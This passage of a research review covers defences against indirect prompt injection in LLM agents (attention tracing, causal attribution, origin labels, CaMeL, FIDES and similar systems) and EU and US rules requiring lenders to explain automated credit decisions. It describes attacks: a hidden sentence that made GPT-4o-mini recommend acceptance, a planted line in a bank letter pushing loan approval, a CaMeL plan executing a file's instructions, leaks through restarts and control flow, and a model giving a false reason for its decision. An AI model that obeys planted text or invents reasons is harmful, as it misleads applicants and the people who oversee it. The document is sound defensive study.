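One of their cases closely resembles the bank letter. They asked GPT-4o-mini to review an online research paper that contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace searched the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds and gave its highest score to the passage with the instruction. GPT-4o-mini's attention weights are not public, so the researchers used Llama's instead. An auditor could find a hidden sentence this way, but Llama's attention does not record how GPT-4o-mini reached its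 decision.

AttnTrace also held up fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. Precision and recall stayed at 1.0 against one kind of attack. Against another, precision was 0.78 to 0.84 and recall 0.77 to 0.87.

However, the tool ranks passages by influence and always returns some, even for a clean file. For a sound loan decision, it might return the lines with the applicant's balances. Someone still has to judge whether a returned passage is evidence or a command. Wang, Geng and colleagues gave the top three passages to an existing detector of planted instructions. This detector had raised a false alarm for every clean file when given full-length texts. With only the three passages, it raised false alarms for 6% of clean files and missed 0% to 21% of the attacks, depending on their type.

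*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao et al., 2025) introduces Rennervate, a system that tries to detect injected instructions from the model's attention. It learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention occur when text acts as an instruction. It then scores every token, averages each score with those of its neighbours, and deletes the tokens that appear to be injected. The rest of the document stays, so a lender could in principle remove the white sentence and keep the balances. When other researchers tested Rennervate on four sets of attacks, it missed between 0.9% and 11.6% of them.

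### Testing an action before it happens

An agent that sends money or changes records can do harm before anyone notices a bad output. Two systems from 2026 therefore test each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

CausalArmor, which Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) present in *CausalArmor*, compares the influence of the user's request with that of each piece of untrusted text, such as a web page or an email. It does this only for privileged actions, those with serious or irreversible effects. The influence of item $X$ on a proposed action $Y$ in context $C$ is the drop in log-probability when $X$ is missing, divided by the number of tokens in the action:

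$$\bar\Delta_X=\frac{\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

CausalArmor flags an untrusted item $S$ if $\bar\Delta_S>\bar\Delta_U-\tau$, where $U$ is the user's request and the margin $\tau$ is normally zero. Suppose an agent proposes to record a loan approval, written as ten tokens. Removing the loan officer's request lowers the log-probability of those tokens by 3, and removing the bank letter lowers it by 8. Dividing by ten gives $\bar\Delta_U=0.3$ and $\bar\Delta_S=0.8$, so CausalArmor flags the letter.

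An honest letter with strong evidence could produce the same scores. A false alarm does limited harm because CausalArmor lets the agent choose again instead of blocking the action. Before the agent does so, another model rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, since that reasoning may repeat the instruction. Without this step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

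Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities this test needs, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B. They also prove that an attack on an agent taking $T$ steps succeeds with probability at most

$$T\cdot|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|\cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ is the number of harmful actions available. The margin $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action without the untrusted text, and $\gamma$ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With ten steps, five harmful actions and a combined margin of 8, the limit is 1.7%. But the proof assumes that $\gamma$ is positive, which amounts to assuming that the cleaning works.

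Removing one item at a time can miss redundant influences, as Wang, Zou and colleagues also warn. In the AttnTrace tests with a repeated instruction, one-at-a-time removal found planted passages with a precision of only 0.17 to 0.21. CausalArmor may do better because it compares each item with the user's request instead of with other passages. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the redundancy problem and suggest testing groups of items in future work.

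*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating reading a text from obeying it. It distinguishes the evidence a text supplies from the control the text exerts over what the agent does. AttriGuard keeps the text but weakens its control by turning computer-style structures into plain prose and commands into reports. For example, an order to approve the loan would become a remark that the letter calls for approval. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.

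At each step, AttriGuard runs the agent a second time with the rewritten text and the same past actions. If the second run proposes the same action as the first, AttriGuard allows it. If the second run proposes the same kind of action with different details, another model judges whether the original action still fits the user's task. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the action and returns a warning. The agent always acts on the original text because rewriting can lose useful details. When He and colleagues gave an agent only the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

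Both groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash under an attack that poses as a message from the user.

| | CausalArmor | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without defence | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Attack success with defence | 0.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without defence | 53.6% | 57.6% |
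| Ordinary tasks completed with defence | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| Running time under attack, relative to no defence | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

AttriGuard's running time was measured on a related attack, and its tests excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases as outside its scope. Neither defense raises task completion for every model. CausalArmor lowered completion from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, and AttriGuard lowered it from 59.8% to 54.3% for Llama 3.3. In runs without attacks, CausalArmor added only 22% to 30% to the running time, because it doesn't rewrite text until it raises a flag.

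Attacks that adapt to their target succeeded more often. On another benchmark, CausalArmor reduced their success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. In a test of 61 cases, with up to 200 attempts per case, AttriGuard let through 6.6% with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 29.5% and 24.6% for the best of the other defences. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase AttriGuard's failures with Gemini.

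In all of AttriGuard's failures, the injected aim could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. This is a serious limitation for the lender, because the white sentence calls for an approval, one of the two answers the loan officer asked for, and the action would look normal whatever caused it. AttriGuard also checks only actions that use tools. It excludes attacks that affect only text, such as a biased review, so it would not cover a model that simply writes "approve". If the lender's system recorded decisions through a tool, AttriGuard could reword the command as a report and test whether the model still approved the loan, but a borderline decision might change or stay the same for unrelated reasons.

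### Telling the model where text came from

An ordinary transformer receives the lender's instructions and the bank letter as one sequence of tokens, distinguished only by wording and position. Software around a model can track where each piece came from, and the model itself can use this information too. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) gives every token one of four origin labels: the operator's instructions (0), the model's own words (1), the user's input and other trusted text (2), or untrusted external text (3). The application assigns the labels before the model runs, so an attacker can't change them by rewording a document.

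The labels enter the model in two places. Each label has a learned vector, the origin embedding, which the model adds to the token's own vector. A learned multiplier keeps this signal from fading as the network rescales its vectors. The second change is to the attention score for position $i$ reading from position $j$:

$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B_{r_i r_j}$$

The labels of the two positions are $r_i$ and $r_j$, and $B$ is a table of 16 numbers that all heads and layers share. At the start of safety training, these numbers are strongly negative for attention from the model's own words or the user's text to external text, and zero elsewhere, and training then adjusts them.

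This bias reduces attention without blocking it. Suppose a head gives the income and a token in the bank letter equal scores. A bias of −10 lowers the letter token's weight from 0.5 to about 0.00005. But the letter's content still affects the score before the bias, so a letter token that scored 10 points higher than the income would still get a weight of 0.5. A route log would show all these connections as open. The zeros in $B$ also let operator text read external text freely, which is harmless if the operator's instructions come first, as Zhang and colleagues assume. If a lender placed some of its instructions after the letter, they could pick up information from it and pass it on.

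Zhang and colleagues retrained existing models first on ordinary tasks with labels, then on 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of which contained an injected instruction. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The middle column is for a model with similar safety training but no origin components.

| Test set | Original model | Safety training only | With origin components |
|---|---|---|---|
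| SEP (same kind of data as in training) | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack (classification) | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel (classification) | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor (mathematics problems) | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

The origin components made little difference on familiar data but helped on new kinds of attack. The percentages for DataSentinel imply only about 58 attacked cases, so the true success rate could be as high as about 5% despite the reported zero.

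To measure usefulness, the researchers had another model compare the modified models' answers to 805 open-ended requests with those of the original models. A score of 50% means equal quality. The four modified models scored 42.7%, 48.8%, 49.5% and 60.9%. These requests don't test whether a model can still use an external document as evidence.

The bias provided most of the finished Llama model's resistance to injected instructions. When the researchers set it to zero, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original. The rest of the model had apparently not learned to disregard injected instructions. An auditor would therefore have to confirm that the software applied the bias in the run under review. With the bias in place, two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, though the paper's text gives 0.9% for the second. With safety training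 alone, the same attacks succeeded 3.2% and 19.7% of the time.

Under the stated security goal, external text may influence the output as long as the output doesn't reflect any instructions in that text. The lender needs this distinction, but the bias can't make it because it weakens attention to all text labeled external. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate documents as well as injected instructions. In their training examples, only the injected text was labeled external, and the document around it counted as trusted. A lender doesn't know in advance which sentence of a letter was planted. If it labels the whole letter external, the model loses much of the evidence about the applicant's balances, but if it labels the letter trusted, the bias doesn't stop the white sentence.

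## Tracking the origin of data outside the model

A lender can also let a model read the whole bank letter and restrict what happens afterwards. Software around the model gives each piece of data a provenance label, which records its source and how far the lender trusts it. The software then works out labels for everything computed from that data, and checks the labels before it carries out an action such as recording an approval. Security researchers call this information-flow control. Ordinary code makes the checks, so the wording of a hidden sentence has no effect on them.

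### Why labels spread

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. With $\sqcup$ standing for this combination, a result $y$ computed from $x_1,\dots,x_n$ gets the label

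$$\ell(y)=\ell(x_1)\sqcup\cdots\sqcup\ell(x_n)$$

For actions with serious consequences, the software can require that the decision to act and all the details of the action be trusted.

In an ordinary program, the list $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is usually short. A line that adds salary and bonus depends only on those two numbers in the loan file. A call to a language model has no such short list, because any part of the prompt may affect the reply, even a part the reply doesn't quote. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the combined label of everything in the prompt. The reply then becomes part of the prompt for the next call, so one untrusted letter makes every later step untrusted.

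*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses an older term for this, label creep. The rule in *APPA* (2026) has the same effect, because the set of permitted readers can only shrink and the level of trust can only fall as an agent combines more data.

Costa and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark to measure how label checks affect task completion. A basic agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks without the checks, but 37.5% and 20.0% with them. The checks hardly affected travel tasks, because many of them need only tools that the rules allow even after the agent has read untrusted text.

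### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, stores each extracted value with labels, and checks the rules before every tool call.

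For a loan application, the program might query the quarantined model for the closing balance in the bank letter, compare it with a threshold and record a decision. A sentence hidden in the letter could make the quarantined model report a false balance, but it couldn't add a step to the program, such as emailing the file to an outsider.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a much larger loss when they ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Adding rule checks reduced task completion from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. The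 margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, and banking is only one of AgentDojo's four environments.

In these runs, writing the plan first provided most of the protection. Even without rule checks, attacks succeeded in only five of the 622 attacked runs that finished. With rule checks, none succeeded in any completed run. Garby and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the attacks need tool calls that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. The separation can still fail if the plan lets the data it reads determine which tools run. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL twice wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file, and the attacker's instructions then determined which tools it used.

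### FIDES: hiding data until the agent needs it

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, chooses its steps one at a time instead of writing a complete program first. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If it reads the contents, the conversation takes on their label.

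The planning model can also send a question about the variable to an isolated model without tools. The answer goes into a new variable, and the software can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label then records the answer's origin and format. A rule could accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries at most one bit, while rejecting untrusted free text.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking the agent.

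| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks on average across the four environments, while the basic agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks from 8 to 16 percentage points, so some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. A better model can't recover all of the loss, because the right action in about 44% of the banking tasks depends on what the agent reads, and many of these tasks ask it to follow instructions in a file.

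No attack succeeded in breaking the rules when FIDES ran with checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes, which Costa and colleagues excluded after inspecting them. They exclude, among others, attacks that change only the text of a reply, because their rules treat replies to the user as harmless. If a lender's model only writes "approve" for the loan officer to read, the rules don't cover that decision.

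### The loan file in FIDES

Suppose instead that the agent records its decision with a tool. Income, debts and payment history come from sources the lender trusts, and the bank letter is untrusted.

| Step | What the planning model receives | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The loan officer asks for a decision | The request | Trusted |
| The agent reads the file | Income, debts, payment history and a variable name in place of the letter | Trusted |
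| The isolated model checks whether the letter shows savings above \$10,000 | The name of a variable that holds the answer | Trusted |
| The agent opens the answer | "Yes" | Untrusted, limited to yes or no |
| The agent tries to record "approve" | The result of the rule check | Untrusted, limited to yes or no |

A strict rule stops the software from recording the approval, because the decision now depends on untrusted data. The lender could have the agent decide without opening the answer, but then the letter could not affect the decision even if its balances were genuine.

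Under a looser rule that accepts an untrusted yes or no, the software records the approval. The white sentence never reaches the planning model, so it can't make the agent send money or email the file. But it might make the isolated model answer "yes" when the letter shows no savings. If the applicant's approval depends on savings, that one bit is enough to reverse the decision. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

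The lender could also use confidentiality labels for a protected attribute. For example, it could label the sex marker confidential and block the recording tool from accepting anything with that label. This would cover data computed from the marker, but not a postcode that stands in for ethnicity unless the lender labelled the postcode too.

### Flows through control decisions

FIDES's formal guarantee for confidential data is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that the agent copies or computes with, but not implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of steps reveals confidential information. For example, if the agent contacts an outside investigator only when a file contains a confidential fraud warning, the investigator can infer the warning from being contacted, even if the message contains nothing confidential.

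Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would forbid nearly every call with visible effects once the agent had read confidential data. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody can tell from a given run whether a permitted value was harmless or a leak. The gap matters less for prompt injection, because FIDES can also require that the decision to call a tool be trusted.

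*SPA* (2026) closes this gap by checking a plan before it runs and giving each step the labels of the conditions that control it. If the agent messages the investigator only when there is a fraud warning, the message inherits the warning's label, even if its text doesn't mention the warning.

CaMeL labels the steps inside a conditional too, but Garby and colleagues found that it can miss a step that doesn't run. In a simplified version of their example, `low` and `high` both start as true and public, and the balance is secret:

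`if balance > limit: low = False`

`if low: high = False`

If the balance is above the limit, the first line makes `low` false and labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment in the second line, so `high` stays true and public. If the balance is lower, `low` stays true and public, and the second line makes `high` false and labels it public. Either way, `high` reveals whether the balance is above the limit. To avoid this, the software has to account for both branches, as the Dennings' check did.

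A second leak comes from the code that restarts CaMeL after an error. Whether the rules blocked a run can reveal one bit about a secret. The restart code is outside the label tracking, so an attacker who can trigger many restarts could recover the whole secret one bit at a time.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus, to rule out such gaps. Programs in it can question a model, copy a conversation for a side task, clear a conversation, and run code that the model has written. Every value and every conversation has a label. A reply takes the label of the whole conversation, so labels still spread through a model call. Programs limit this spread by putting untrusted text in its own conversation.

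The main theorem is a version of noninterference for programs with random outputs. Take two runs whose starting data differ only in ways that an observer may not see, such as two bank letters when the observer sees only trusted results. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of everything the observer can see in each run. The theorem states that some $\omega$ exists with

$$\mu\le\omega,\qquad \nu\le\omega,\qquad \sum_q\omega(q)\le 1$$

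where $q$ ranges over the possible visible results. If both runs always finish, then $\mu$ and $\nu$ are identical, and the letter has no effect on trusted results. If a run may stop early, for instance because a check blocks it, the probabilities can differ slightly. Suppose the program stops early 2% of the time with one letter and 4% with the other. No trusted result can then be more than four percentage points likelier with one letter than with the other.

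The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during the run. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, and their proofs apply directly to the software that runs the programs and calls the model. The lender must still label its data correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

The language also lets a program declare untrusted data trusted, which the researchers call endorsement. This deliberately weakens the guarantee about untrusted data, but a second theorem shows that it can't weaken the guarantee about secrets.

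In the banking tests, the researchers' own agent, Randori, completed 64.6% of the tasks with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with checks. Part of the advantage comes from endorsement; Randori completed 54.2% without it. Randori also implements only some of CaMeL's rules, so the comparison is imperfect.

Two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs failed. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The same attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. A bank letter with forged balances would present the same problem, because a provenance label records where a figure came from but not whether it is true.

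### Judging influence after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's run after it finishes instead of restricting the agent while it works. NeuroTaint records which outside sources the agent read, including material saved in one session and used in another. For each sensitive action, it looks for text copied or paraphrased from those sources. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had been replaced with neutral text. The language model only predicts the outcome of that altered run, whereas route replay carries it out.

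Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside text was meant to influence a sensitive action. They scored each system by precision, recall and F1, which combines the first two.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

A system that raised an alarm in every scenario would have scored an F1 of 0.667, higher than FIDES did. This suggests that the benchmark measures something FIDES was not designed to do. FIDES raised 106 false alarms, mostly because it treats a path from an untrusted source to an action as strong evidence of influence. This helps block actions that untrusted text might have caused, but it is a drawback when trying to establish what did cause an action.

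FIDES also missed 92 real cases. Forty came from four frameworks in which it raised no alarms, possibly because of how the researchers connected it to them. Excluding those frameworks, its F1 would be about 0.58. On two older benchmarks that other researchers built, the two systems scored almost the same.

The benchmark also labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, even if the agent did something else. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. They suggest that this stronger model often resisted the attack before taking any sensitive action.

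NeuroTaint could help an auditor investigate a disputed loan, but it couldn't have stopped the lender from recording the approval. Because it relies on similarity scores and a model's judgement, a clean result doesn't prove that the hidden sentence had no influence.

### Narrowing the labels

An output that didn't depend on the bank letter shouldn't need the letter's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating the influence of different sources inside a model as an open problem. Siddiqui and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem without looking inside the model.

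Their software first runs the model on everything and records the answer $y$. It then tests whether documents with a more permissive label $L'$ would support that answer nearly as well:

$$U\big(p(y\mid x,C)\big)-U\big(p(y\mid x,C_{L'})\big)\le\lambda$$

Here $x$ is the request, $C$ is the full set of documents, and $C_{L'}$ contains only the documents that $L'$ allows. The score $U$ is the negative of perplexity, and $\lambda$ is the permitted loss. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 with the letter and 0.8 without it. Perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.25, so with $\lambda=0.2$ the software can leave the letter out.

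The software then runs the model again without the letter and returns the new answer with a trusted label. The guarantee comes from this second run. If the test underestimates the letter's influence, the answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from the letter.

However, the letter can affect whether the lender gets a trusted answer, because the test depends on the letter. If a hidden sentence in it changes the first answer, the letter could appear necessary, and the software would then keep the untrusted label. This is a small version of encoding, since the choice of documents can carry information even when the text of the answer doesn't.

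In artificial tests with 14 documents, the method identified exactly the right labels in 86% of cases. In tests on news articles, an answer sometimes needed only the trusted article, so its label could be narrowed. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method narrowed 57% of the labels it could have, but with a 70-billion-parameter one it narrowed only 39%. The method needs few extra runs when the only labels are trusted and untrusted, but the number of runs can grow exponentially if every document has its own label.

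*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to using a route log. In one version of the system, a trained classifier predicts which parts of a conversation the next step needs. It uses attention from a small open model that reads the conversation, not from the model running the agent, and its predictions were right 81% of the time in testing. The software combines the labels of the parts predicted to be needed and removes any text with a more restrictive label before the agent's model runs. As in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, safety depends on removing the text, so a wrong prediction can make the agent less useful without letting forbidden text through. The system asks the user to confirm any action that would still break the rules. On AgentDojo, it prevented every attack that violated the rules, and task completion under attack fell by less than 2%.

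Neither system treats a closed connection as proof that the original output was independent of an input, and it appears that no published system does. If a log could prove this independence, the software could narrow a label without a second run. The log would have to show that no path led from the letter to the answer in any layer, including through words the model had already written. Closed connections would have to pass on nothing, which rules out gates applied after the softmax. The lender would also have to prove that the log came from the run that produced the decision.

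The letter also must not affect which connections are open, which rules out the learned gates of Draye and colleagues. A fixed mask meets this condition, but the software could then determine from the mask alone which labels apply, and the log would only confirm that the mask was applied.

A log would be more useful if the route varied between applications but depended only on trusted data. For example, a selector that read only income, debts and payment history could let the decision use the letter only for borderline applications. For the others, the log could justify labelling the decision as trusted even if the letter stayed in the prompt for another purpose, such as drafting a reply to the applicant. Borderline decisions would still have to carry the letter's untrusted label.

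## What the law requires an explanation to contain

When a lender uses an automated process to turn down an applicant, European Union law requires it to explain how the process reached its result. United States credit law requires the lender to give the main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Neither law requires a route log, but a lender could use one to prepare its explanation, and a regulator could use one to check whether the explanation is true.

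### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

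A decision still falls under Article 22 if a loan officer simply passes on the model's answer. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement and don't count a token review. The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now permits most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

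Article 22 also prohibits basing an automated decision on data revealing ethnic origin, religion, health or certain other characteristics, unless the applicant explicitly consents or a law allows it in the public interest. Sex is not on the list, so a ban on using the sex marker has to come from anti-discrimination law. Because the restriction concerns use, a lender whose files state ethnicity would need to prove that no change to that entry can change the decision.

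### When a credit score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

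The German court that referred the case pointed out that if only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA owes no explanation under Article 15(1)(h), and the lender, which does owe one, doesn't have the information. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, the EU Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. The judges also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

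An explanation may have to cover more than one system. If the loan file contains a score from an agency, the lender's route log can show a path from the score to the answer, but not how the agency calculated the score. An auditor would need the agency's records for that.

The German provision at issue also contained a rule that a route log is unusually well suited to checking. A company could use a score only if the underlying data were demonstrably relevant and were not exclusively address data. If it used address data, it had to tell the person beforehand and document the notice. In the earlier example of a model that approves everyone in one postcode, all 1,000 logs show a single path from the postcode to the answer, which would be strong evidence of a breach. The referring court doubted, however, that the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

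### A dispute over a phone contract

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) settled much of what Article 15(1)(h) requires. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

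An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the enforcement court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

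The CJEU held that applicants have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision, and the company must explain the decision even if its system is complex. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

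A raw route log is very close to a detailed description of every step. For the loan file, it could list about nine million open connections, so sending it to the applicant would not explain anything. The lender has to summarize the log in a few sentences, and the summary can introduce errors, as happened with the circuits that reproduced a model's answers by a method the model wasn't using. The explanation must be faithful to what was "actually applied" and also simplified enough to be "concise", but the court didn't say how much accuracy a lender may give up for brevity.

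The CJEU suggested that an explanation might be clear enough if it showed the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. A log of one run can't show this, because someone has to change the data and run the model again. The rerun must also let the route change, as in the replay with the altered sex marker, because the applicant needs to know what would have happened with different data.

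The CJEU rejected trade secrecy as a general ground for refusal. A company that considers the information protected must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The court also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply adequate information.

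This procedure gives a route log a plausible legal use. The applicant would receive a short explanation, and the authority would receive the log and whatever it needs to replay the run. In CK's case, the applicant could see that the explanation conflicted with the refusal, but not which was wrong. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the profiling behind the refusal and the result it had sent her. With a log that provably came from the original run, an authority could check that explanation without relying on the company's word.

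### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers further rights when a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant can also express a view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

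*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the directive has a lower threshold than the GDPR. Automated processing only has to be "involved", so a loan officer who weighs the model's answer along with other evidence still owes an explanation. In France, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026), the lender must tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the decision. A review of the decision doesn't oblige the lender to grant the loan.

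Article 18(3) requires the assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, to the extent necessary and proportionate. A path from the first name to the answer would give a supervisor reason to ask questions under this rule but, as with other open paths, it wouldn't prove that the name affected the answer.

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article doesn't mention a model's internal connections, and a lender could probably comply with a log of inputs, outputs and errors. Companies that use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

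Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Górski argues that this doesn't apply to credit scoring, because under Article 86(3) the right applies "only to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide it. That wording may leave the right in place for loans secured on a home, which the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover.

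The high-risk duties, including Article 12, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. It is less clear whether the delay extends to Article 86, which is in the chapter on monitoring systems after they go on the market. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so an applicant might have trouble relying on it before December 2027.

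### Specific reasons in American law

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but in lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific reasons. The lender must give the principal reasons, and citing its internal policies or a low score isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant wouldn't see how a factor relates to repayment. It also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

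The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation, has changed its position on AI several times. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes how the bureau first emphasised the rule's flexibility and protected one company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data. Under new leadership, the bureau became stricter, stating in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't avoid giving reasons by claiming that its model is too complex to explain. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty to give reasons remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

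In November 2025, the bureau also proposed amending Regulation B so that a neutral rule's unequal effects would no longer count as discrimination under the act. The approval rates of 80% and 20% in the postcode example would then not violate the act by themselves, though deliberately using the postcode as a substitute for ethnicity still could. Evidence of which inputs a lender used, and why, would matter more than a comparison of outcomes.

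A model that writes its own explanation can fail to give the actual reasons the law requires. In the mortgage tests by Agarwal and colleagues, a model cited "credit history" when the prompt contained none. A lender that copied this into its notice would have given a false reason. A route log can also rule out a reason based on an item that is in the file. If no path leads from income to the answer, and income did not affect which connections opened, "insufficient income" can't be a true reason.

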